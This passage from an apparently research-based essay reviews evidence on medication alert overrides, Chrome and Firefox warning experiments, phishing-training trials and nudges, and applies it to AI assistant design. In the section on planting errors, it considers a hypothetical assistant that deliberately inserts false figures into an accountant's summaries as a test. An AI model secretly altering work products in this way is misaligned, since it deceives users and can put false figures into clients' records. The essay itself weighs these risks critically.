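Doctors override most medication alerts. Published override rates for drug-interaction alerts range from 55% to 98%. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts in hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines, and staff overrode 95% of the alerts. Inpatient orders produced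 more than three alerts per medicine.

A high override rate, like a high click-through rate, doesn't show whether users were wrong to dismiss the warnings. In the first row of the earlier table, a user who judged every alert correctly would still override 85% of them. The share of overrides that were appropriate is a more useful measure.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* measured how often doctors were right to override drug-interaction alerts in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate, but the others exposed patients to heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

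Less selective software may give doctors even more reason to override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed patients' records and found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

These percentages depend partly on who judges the overrides. According to the penicillin review, prescribers judged most of their own overrides of allergy alerts to be appropriate. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers found that staff wrongly overrode allergy alerts more often than any other kind, with possible consequences ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock.

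The timing of an alert also affects how disruptive it is to act on. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. One said of a prompt about a patient's resuscitation status that "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". Even a correct and important alert could interrupt something more urgent.

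### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts because there are many of them or because few are informative. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort through and too little of it is useful. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it, much as in habituation.

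The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. Their software showed them about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results were mostly consistent with overload. Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% relative drop in a clinician's acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a further 10% relative drop. Seeing more patients made no difference. If a clinician overrode a drug alert once, the chance of overriding it when it reappeared for that patient,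 with no new information for the clinician, was 99.9%.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month they were introduced. If people were tiring of the reminders, acceptance should have started high and fallen. This happened with only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for older patients, and the researchers attribute that drop to patients having already had the vaccine elsewhere.

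This evidence against desensitisation is weaker than it may appear. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so by the time the new reminders arrived they may have been tuning out anything that looked like an alert, as the experiments on generalisation would predict. Acceptance would then start low and stay there. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence on overload is limited too, because the researchers compared clinicians rather than changing how many alerts each one received. Clinicians who received more reminders also tended to have more complicated patients, and statistical adjustment may not have removed the whole difference.

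Designers could change how alerts look or retire old ones if desensitisation were the main problem. If the main problem is overload, a new appearance will do little, and the software should show fewer useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues recommend first reducing repeated alerts for the same patient, which the software can identify without medical judgement.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

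Removing the other useless alerts is harder because someone has to decide which ones they are. Several groups use machine learning to do this. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a system called MedAware to look for prescriptions that may be mistakes. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rule-based software. The paper also reports that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions.

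That is a large improvement in the value of each alert. But if the eightfold figure is also a rate per alert, as the figure for relevance seems to be, the total number of changed prescriptions fell by more than 90%. Some of the changes that no longer happened may have been unnecessary, but others may have protected patients. MedAware also finds problems that ordinary rules miss. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have given 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid.

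Another approach is to predict which alerts doctors will override and hide those. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (2024) describes a model that predicted overrides with 91 to 96% accuracy. But doctors in the Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, so a program that predicted "override" every time would have been 95% accurate there while hiding every alert. A model trained on doctors' past responses also reproduces their mistakes. If it had been trained on the heavy overriders in the Harvard practices, about a third of the overrides it copied would have been inappropriate.

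Filtering alerts by facts about the patient is safer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examines whether patients had already received the drug that set off an allergy alert. If a patient has taken it before without a reaction, the alert is probably false, regardless of how the doctor responded to it. The penicillin review describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines this kind of history with written notes about past reactions. It was more accurate than conventional rules, but its developers had tested it only on synthetic patients.

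Trials of these filters are still fairly weak. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning system called MedGuard in real use, but without a comparison group. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that software that learns which alerts to suppress had been shown to be feasible only at single sites.

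A better trial would have experts review a random sample of both the hidden alerts and the ones doctors see. The hidden alerts matter more if the filter succeeds. Doctors who get three useless alerts per prescription have little reason to treat a missing alert as a sign of safety. If nearly every alert becomes worth reading, the experiments on false alarms suggest that doctors will also rely more on the absence of an alert, and may be less likely to catch a dangerous prescription whose alert the filter has hidden.

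## What made browser security warnings more effective?

Browser makers used to have much the same problem as hospitals. Users dismissed most warnings of some kinds, and many of those warnings were false. But browser makers can test a new warning on thousands of people within weeks. Users heeded about 30% of the certificate warnings in Google's Chrome browser in 2013, and about 72% within three years. Some of that rise came from better design, and some from showing fewer warnings.

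### Why people clicked through so often in the laboratory

A certificate warning, as in Herley's example, may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner has let a certificate expire. Akhawe and Felt reviewed the early laboratory research on these warnings, which found that people often clicked through them. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues found that 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one person could later describe it. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information online. Depending on the browser, 55 to 90% clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's website, and 60 to 100% did so on a university library's.

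These figures were probably too high, because study participants have a task to finish and little reason to expect harm. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, some people logged in to a bank with their own passwords, while others played a role and typed fake ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's experiment, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

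Lab experiments are better for comparing warning designs than for predicting how often people will heed them. In the phishing experiment with the paper clips, Egelman and colleagues found that 79% of people heeded a warning that interrupted them. Only 13% heeded a passive warning, which was not detectably better than no warning. But interrupting people was not always enough. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning gave their details to the fake sites, while 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's did.

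Other researchers found that people hardly used the passive signs in the address bar. Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eye movements of 16 people, and none of them looked at the padlock while browsing normally. Some browsers changed the padlock or the colour of the address bar for websites whose owners had passed a stricter identity check, but this did not help 27 people in another experiment spot phishing sites. By 2013, Chrome and Firefox were relying mainly on warnings that filled the whole page.

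### 25 million warnings outside the laboratory

Akhawe and Felt studied what people do on their own computers, using statistics that consenting Chrome and Firefox users send to the browser makers. They counted responses to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. They studied certificate warnings and also the malware and phishing warnings that appear when a website is on Google's list of dangerous sites.

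| Click-through rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware warning | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warning | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. The people who share their statistics are not a random sample, but Akhawe and Felt suspect that they care less about privacy than other users and click through more warnings. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

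Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and they were fastest with the most common type of error. This is consistent with habituation, but people may also have learned that this error was usually harmless.

At least some users paid attention to the warnings. Chrome's warning described the particular fault, and people clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. The warning about an expired certificate may surprise users because the site has usually worked before. Firefox left the fault out of its main message, and the type of fault made little difference to what its users did. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

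### Why Chrome's certificate warning did so much worse

Clickthrough rates for the two certificate warnings differed by 37 percentage points. One possible reason is that Firefox users had to click three times to get past the warning, while Chrome users had to click only once. But for malware warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome users still clicked through more often. The certificate warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

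The gap may also partly reflect which warnings were counted. Chrome had a built-in list of websites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, on which users could not bypass a certificate warning. Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that users could bypass, so Chrome's figure left out some of the sites where people would probably have been most careful. They estimated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

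Firefox also remembered by default that a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone comes across two sites that trigger warnings, leaves the first for good and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and dismisses one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person sees ten warnings and dismisses nine, a rate of 90%. Akhawe and Felt could not tell how much this difference affected click-through rates, because they had no record of how often people returned to such sites.

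In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) isolated the effect of design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome. They randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven versions of the warning and counted responses to 130,754 warnings over ten days. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's standard warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies, so appearance explained about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. The copy lacked Firefox's final dialog box, where about 15% of Firefox users had turned back. Adding it might have lowered the rate by another 8 points, so design explained an estimated 32% to 54% of the gap.

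Several details that looked promising made almost no difference. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning changed the click-through rate by 0.2 percentage points, and adding an image of a policeman to Chrome's own warning raised it by one point. The copy required two clicks to get past, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The most likely reasons for the copy's success were therefore its wording, layout and choice of default button.

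### Making the safe choice stand out

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues rewrote and redesigned Chrome's warning. The old text referred to certificates, operating systems and security credentials, and readers needed about eleven years of schooling to follow it. The new title was "Your connection is not private", and one sentence beneath it explained that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. Readers needed between six and seven years of schooling to follow the new text.

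The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the page. To continue, a user had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to promote the choice the designer recommends. They tested the text and the design separately, with over 4,000 warnings for each version.

| Text | Design | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
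| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The plainer text raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the grey design raised it by another 26. The grey design both changed the buttons and hid the link, so the experiment can't show which change had more effect. Google released the grey version in August 2014, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement was not just a reaction to something new. Mozilla later gave Firefox's warning a similar "Advanced" button with plainer text behind it.

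People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one. In an online survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. Of those who saw the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 38% for the old text. The only other option was that the computer might get malware, so guessing would have scored 50%. When the warning was for Bank of America's website, only 18% picked bank statements as the information at risk, with either text. Most thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

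It is also unclear how much safer the redesign made people. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, and if nearly all were false, the new design mostly turned people away from harmless sites they wanted to visit. They preferred to err on the side of caution, and they hoped that losing visitors would encourage site owners to fix their certificates. Herley had found no evidence by 2009 that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone, but Felt and colleagues cited warnings that appeared during reported attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on users of Google and GitHub in China. A dissident who read private messages during such an attack could end up in prison.

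### Asking less often

Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), tested what happens when Chrome remembers a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. They randomly assigned users to groups whose decisions lasted for different lengths of time, then counted responses to 1.6 million warnings. They also measured a "regret rate", based on how often people who had ignored a warning heeded it when it came back. A high regret rate suggests the browser is preserving decisions that people would have changed.

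| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Adherence was 19 points higher when Chrome remembered a user's decision to ignore a warning for the longest period tested rather than the shortest, nearly as large an effect as the redesign's. Google chose one week as a compromise between annoying people with repeated warnings and leaving them exposed after a mistake. When it released the change in September 2015, adherence among ordinary users reached 72%. Chrome also forgets the decision early if the site later presents a valid certificate. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi may have caused the first warning, for example, and the user should see a new one if the attacker returns.

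A higher adherence rate may not mean that people became more careful. Suppose users see 100 warnings, heed 56 and dismiss 44, and 25 of the dismissed warnings are repeats for sites they have already decided to trust. If the browser stops showing those 25, users heed 56 out of 75, or about 75%, although nobody has made a different decision. This could explain the entire rise from 56% to 75%. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer needless warnings will also make people take the others more seriously, but their experiment did not separate the two effects. Even if that never happens, users are interrupted much less often.

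This result probably also explains much of the original gap between the browsers. Chrome's adherence rate could be higher or lower than Firefox's depending on how long Chrome stored users' decisions, even with the same warning.

### Why some people still go ahead

Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed browser users at the moment of a real warning and found that users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, which depended on the situation. No single problem, such as habituation, accounted for most of the bad decisions. Most Chrome users see a certificate warning once a month or less, so they have far less opportunity to get used to it than the students in the app-store experiment, who saw about five warnings a day.

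People's response to a warning often depends on how much they trust the website. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited. They responded unpredictably to warnings about sites they had visited before, and on some days ignored more than half of them. Trusting a familiar site is usually sensible, but a well-known news site can carry an infected advertisement without its owner's knowledge. Six people interviewed by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues similarly thought it was safe to ignore a certificate warning on a bank's website because banks have good security. But a bank is unlikely to have misconfigured its site, so a warning there is more likely to indicate a real threat.

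Better wording might correct some of these misunderstandings, but a browser can sometimes spare users the decision altogether. In 2013, when a page included material from a site on Google's list, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the infected part and displayed the rest. Akhawe and Felt think this is why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, depending on which sites had been infected, while Firefox's hardly changed.

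### Fewer false alarms and fewer decisions

Felt ended a talk on the redesign with a to-do list whose first item was "Warn only when under attack". Many false certificate warnings come from Wi-Fi login pages, badly configured websites or computers whose clocks are wrong. Chrome can now recognise some of these cases and tell the user to log in to the Wi-Fi or correct the clock. Since 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt has also issued free certificates automatically, so site owners have less reason to go without a valid one.

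Where a false alarm is unlikely, browsers can block the user from continuing. A website's owner can instruct browsers never to accept a faulty certificate for that site, which works because the owner has promised to keep the certificate valid. Chrome's built-in list did the same for some major sites. In 2013, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Weinberger and Felt found one browser, UC Mini for Android, that never allowed users to continue, which blocked every misconfigured site as well as every dangerous one.

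Browser makers have removed many of the passive security signs. Chrome and Firefox took the verified company name out of the address bar in 2019, and Chrome replaced its padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023. The padlock could mislead the few people who noticed it, because phishing sites can also get the valid certificate needed to display it.

Browsers still use full-page warnings. In October 2025, Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users before opening a public website without an encrypted connection, but would not repeat the question for sites they visit regularly. The certificate warning in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, still offered "Advanced" and "Back to safety". Five participants chose "Back to safety". One chose it after her mother read out the names of both buttons,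 and another took the warning icon to mean "do not look at it". Only a few people made this choice, and researchers were watching, but it illustrates how a clear safe option can help someone who has not followed the explanation.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Designers of AI assistants can copy several of these methods. They can put the reason for a warning in the main message, since almost nobody opens a link to find it. They can avoid asking again about something the user recently decided, and block the few actions that nobody should approve. They can also compare designs by randomly assigning real users to them, as Google did, rather than relying on people who know a researcher is watching.

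AI assistants may not see as large an improvement, because browser warnings have some unusual advantages. They are rare, whereas an agent may ask for approval forty times a day. Google's list of malware and phishing sites is also almost always right, and nobody has a comparable list of harmful commands or wrong answers. An assistant's warnings will therefore often have the same base-rate problem that made most drug alerts false.

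Leaving a suspicious website is nearly always safe, but stopping an AI agent partway through a task may not be. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, refusing the next step could leave the records split between two systems. In that case, a bright blue "Stop" button would steer people towards the more damaging choice.

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) argues that designers must adapt the findings on security warnings before applying them to disinformation, because security warnings deal with harm that typically falls on the individual user, cannot be undone and is hard to avoid without help. An agent that is about to delete someone's only copy of a folder poses that kind of harm, but a chatbot that may have got a historical date wrong does not, since the user can look the date up.

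## Do phishing tests and training make people more careful?

A browser warning appears when someone is about to take a risk. Employers also try to make staff careful in advance by sending them fake phishing emails, perhaps about a parcel or an expiring password. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page explaining that the email was a test and how they could have spotted it. Security teams call this embedded training because people receive it during their ordinary work.

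An AI assistant could test its users the way companies test employees with fake phishing emails. It could occasionally put a false figure in a summary, then explain the mistake to anyone who misses it. Phishing tests are a good guide to whether this would teach people anything, because researchers have tried them on tens of thousands of employees.

### Why it ought to work

Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed embedded training in 2007, drawing on the ideas from learning science that people learn better by doing something than by reading about it, and that feedback helps most right after a mistake. Someone who has just clicked on a fake link has made a real decision and has a reason to wonder what went wrong. If the lesson sticks, it is a boost, an intervention that builds a person's own ability to decide well.

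Early results were encouraging. In laboratory role-playing exercises, people who were trained got better at spotting phishing emails and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. Some workplaces also found that fewer people clicked on the fake emails as testing continued. But most of these workplace studies had no untrained group for comparison. If 20% of staff click on a fake email about holidays in January and 5% click on a fake password reset in June, the training may have worked, or the June email may have been less tempting.

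### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untrained people who received the same emails. Over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The study used ten different emails. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary "404" error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive quiz, and the lesson was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

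The failure rate (the share of people who clicked) averaged 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups that got lessons. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more than the lessons, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the four lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
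| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation rules | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

The effect was likely small in part because few people finished the lessons. Only people who clicked were offered one, about 10% of staff in a typical month. Over half of the lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people reached the end and pressed the "acknowledge" button in only 24% of them. So perhaps 2 or 3% of staff finished a lesson in a typical month. People finished 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so they weren't simply getting tired of them. In one of the earlier laboratory studies, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training.

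People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who were shown one but hadn't finished any. The lesson may not explain this difference, because people who complete an optional security quiz are probably more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that carefulness alone can't explain the result, since people who finished the pages of tips did no better than those who didn't. But finishing the quiz meant answering every question, and people completed only 16% of the general quizzes, compared with 33% of the general tip pages, so the quiz may have singled out a more diligent group. Even if the lesson caused the whole difference, it would reduce a 10% chance of clicking only to about 8%.

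Sophos, a security company, cautions that the trial counted clicks. Some people may click out of curiosity but then refuse to enter a password. The error page may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would make the training look less useful than it was.

Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue. There was no untrained group to compare them with, but if the course had an effect that faded over time, recent trainees should have clicked less often.

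### A trial in which lessons backfired

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. They recorded what people did after clicking and counted "dangerous actions", such as entering a username and password on a fake website or enabling macros in an attachment. Half of the employees saw a lesson after a dangerous action, and the other half saw nothing.

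Employees in the half with lessons took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the other half. The gap came mainly from people who fell for two or more emails. Any effect of the lesson should appear in this group, since employees saw the lesson only after making a mistake.

The lesson may have reassured people. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the lesson page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page appeared because the company had blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and their answers can't show that feeling safe made anyone less careful.

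Warnings did much better in the same trial. Above each fake email, a third of the employees saw a short notice saying that the email looked suspicious, a third saw a longer notice that listed the reasons, and a third saw no notice.

| Warning on the email | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|
| None | 2,994 |
| Short | 998 |
| Detailed | 893 |

The short and detailed warnings each cut dangerous actions by at least two-thirds, and the difference between them was small enough to be chance. Unlike the lesson, a warning reaches people while they are deciding what to do, including people who have never made a mistake.

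But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, giving employees reason to discount its warnings, as doctors do with drug alerts. Some employees may also have worked out that a warning meant a test. So the two-thirds reduction is probably close to the most such warnings could achieve.

The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it at a steady rate for the full 15 months. About 10% of reports of the fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Reports were right 68% of the time, and software dealt with most of the false ones, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, employees reported emails from 252 real phishing campaigns. One early report can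 lead a company to block the same email for everyone else, so a minority of alert employees can provide a lot of protection.

### Lack of knowledge or lack of attention?

A lesson page both teaches people about phishing and reminds them that it exists. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over six weeks. Some people who entered their login details saw a lesson page immediately. Others got no lesson at first, but received an email the next morning saying that they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed another. A control group received no feedback. The table covers only people who fell for at least one email.

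| Response to a mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Reminder email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The reminder and the lesson both worked better than no response, and they did not differ significantly in how often people entered their details again. People who got the reminder clicked on fewer links than those who got the lesson. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content of the lesson adds little.

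The "reminder" also contained a threat and went to the employee's manager, so people may have been more careful because they were embarrassed or wanted to avoid the training. The groups were small, and six weeks is too short to learn whether either effect lasts.

Interviews with 25 of the employees support the researchers' conclusion. Twenty of them had fallen for at least two of the three emails. Nearly all of those who had seen the lesson page remembered it, but almost none had read it, usually because they were busy or understood at once that they had failed a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the rules. One person who had clicked all three links explained, "That's just my way of working." Such people know what a phishing email looks like but aren't thinking about phishing while they clear their inbox.

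The trial also tested the idea that a lesson works best straight after the mistake. Another group got the lesson by email the next morning, with a week to complete it, and did about as well as those who saw it immediately. This result doesn't support the idea, but it's not quite a fair test of timing, because managers made sure that people took the delayed lesson, while the immediate one was voluntary.

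If reminders are what matter, their frequency could explain why lessons helped in one trial and backfired in another. The emails were nearly two months apart on average in the 2021 trial, long enough for people to forget a reminder, and a few weeks apart in the 2024 trial. The researchers suggest this explanation, but nobody has tested it by randomly varying the gap. It would also explain only why a benefit disappeared, not why the lessons did harm.

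### The case for the defence, and newer evidence

KnowBe4, which sells phishing tests, used records of 32 million users at over 60,000 organisations for *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023), and found that groups who took frequent tests were better at detecting phishing. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and organisations that test their staff often may also take security more seriously in other ways.

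Other defenders blame the way companies use the tests. On the blog of Hoxhunt, another training company, Ira Winkler compares the tests to a violin, which is not at fault if someone plays it badly. Love, in *Coffee With Jim*, argues that success depends on timing, because people forget tests that come too seldom and tune out tests that come too often. These objections are reasonable, since the trials tested training as companies usually provide it, and Ho and colleagues accept that a very different kind might work. But someone who believes in a better programme should be able to show in a randomised trial that it works better than no training.

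There is some evidence that the design of the training matters. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 fake emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase almost vanished when the page had an emotional or rule-of-thumb message and urged people to report suspicious emails. That finding is tentative because it rests on only 17 lesson pages.

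Everyone at the university who clicked was shown a lesson, so the analysis can't show whether they would have done better without one. But the results cast doubt on how much the lessons taught. By the researchers' main estimate, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 11 percentage points if that email used all the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by only 4 points if it used none of them. If people had learned to recognise the tactics that fooled them, they should have done best when the next email used them again.

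*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested lessons given in advance. At an American financial technology company, 12,511 employees received a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training, and were later sent one fake email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained employees. The untrained group had only 462 people because the company needed nearly everyone to complete the course for legal reasons. Because that group was so small, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. This rules out a large benefit, but not one as small as the 1.7-point reduction at UC San Diego Health.

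A 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies by researchers at Leiden University found that training clearly improved people's knowledge and attitudes but hardly changed their behaviour, according to a research review by the news site Cybersecurity Dive. The review also describes a 2019 study in which a healthcare organisation required employees who had clicked on at least five fake emails to take a course. They continued to click more than their colleagues did. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, June 2026) still calls the value of phishing tests "hotly-debated".

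Ho and colleagues would rather spend the money on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Such a manager wouldn't fill in the password on a fake bank page, so it can protect even someone who has forgotten about phishing.

### Planting errors in an assistant's work

Suppose an accounting firm's AI assistant occasionally changes a figure in a summary. If the accountant approves the summary, the assistant reveals the error, corrects it and explains how to check such figures.

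With planted errors, the firm could learn how many accountants miss a particular wrong figure, and which of two review screens helps them catch more of the same errors. But a single score means little unless the firm also knows how hard the errors were to spot. At UC San Diego Health, the failure rate ranged from under 2% to 31% depending on the phishing email. Rozema and Davis point out that a company can meet a 2% target by sending emails that are easy to spot. An accounting firm could likewise make its accountants look more careful than they are by planting absurd figures.

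There is less reason to expect planted errors to teach. Accountants who miss one are probably busy, and may close the explanation as quickly as the hospital staff closed theirs. They also already know that AI systems make mistakes. Those who happen to catch the error get no lesson, even though they may miss the next one. The corrections could also give false reassurance, because an accountant who has missed five planted errors and seen the assistant fix them all might conclude that it catches its own mistakes. It would not catch the real ones, because it has no record of them.

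Planted errors might still keep users alert while the planting continues. They make errors more common, so users have more reason to look for them, and the 2024 trial suggests that a reminder can help for at least a few weeks. To test whether users had learned anything more lasting, the firm could stop planting errors for a random half of its accountants and compare how many real errors each half catches some months later.

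Planting errors also has risks that phishing tests mostly avoid. A fake phishing email does no damage if nobody notices it, but a false figure could end up in a client's tax return if the correction fails or comes too late. Accountants who know that the assistant sometimes plants errors may waste time rechecking correct figures, or stop using it.

Lain, Jost and colleagues suggest replacing surprise phishing tests with announced drills, much as fire drills went from surprises to scheduled exercises. The email would say it was a test and ask the employee to practise reporting it. Similarly, an assistant could give accountants ten practice summaries, tell them that one contains an error, and ask them to find it. Everyone would get the practice, including people who had never missed an error, and no false figure would enter real work. The researchers didn't test such drills, and people who know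 there is an error will look harder than usual, so a drill would not measure everyday care well.

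## Should an assistant steer the choice or teach the user?

Employers use phishing lessons to make staff more skilful, and warnings to change what staff do with a particular email. Designers of AI assistants face the same choice. Suppose a user asks an assistant to put all their savings into one company's shares. The assistant could preselect a fund of several hundred companies on the order form and let the user change it. Or it could explain a simple rule, such as dividing the money equally among several investments, and let the user fill in the form.

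Preselecting the fund is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein (2008) define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Explaining the rule is a boost, which *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) defines as an intervention that targets people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour.

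Their own example is Save More Tomorrow, a nudge in which employees agree in advance to pay more into their pension with each pay rise. It works because giving up future money feels easier than giving up today's, and because few people bother to drop out later. A boost might instead teach employees the equal-division rule, or help them imagine their older selves living on the savings.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was probably a boost. For the investor, the test would look at what they buy a year later on a website with no assistant. Because the test classifies interventions by their results, whatever the designer intended, a nudge that people meet every day for years may count as a boost if it leaves a habit behind, while a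 lesson that everyone forgets would not.

Warnings and reminders, which make up most deliberate friction, are harder to classify. Sunstein calls them "educative nudges", and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think these largely overlap with short-term boosts, which help with one decision without leaving a lasting skill.

### How much do nudges change?

Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined over 440 measured effects from more than 200 studies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes their work as the most comprehensive meta-analysis of nudging. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 overview, reports that the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a typical person to about the 67th percentile of people who were not nudged.

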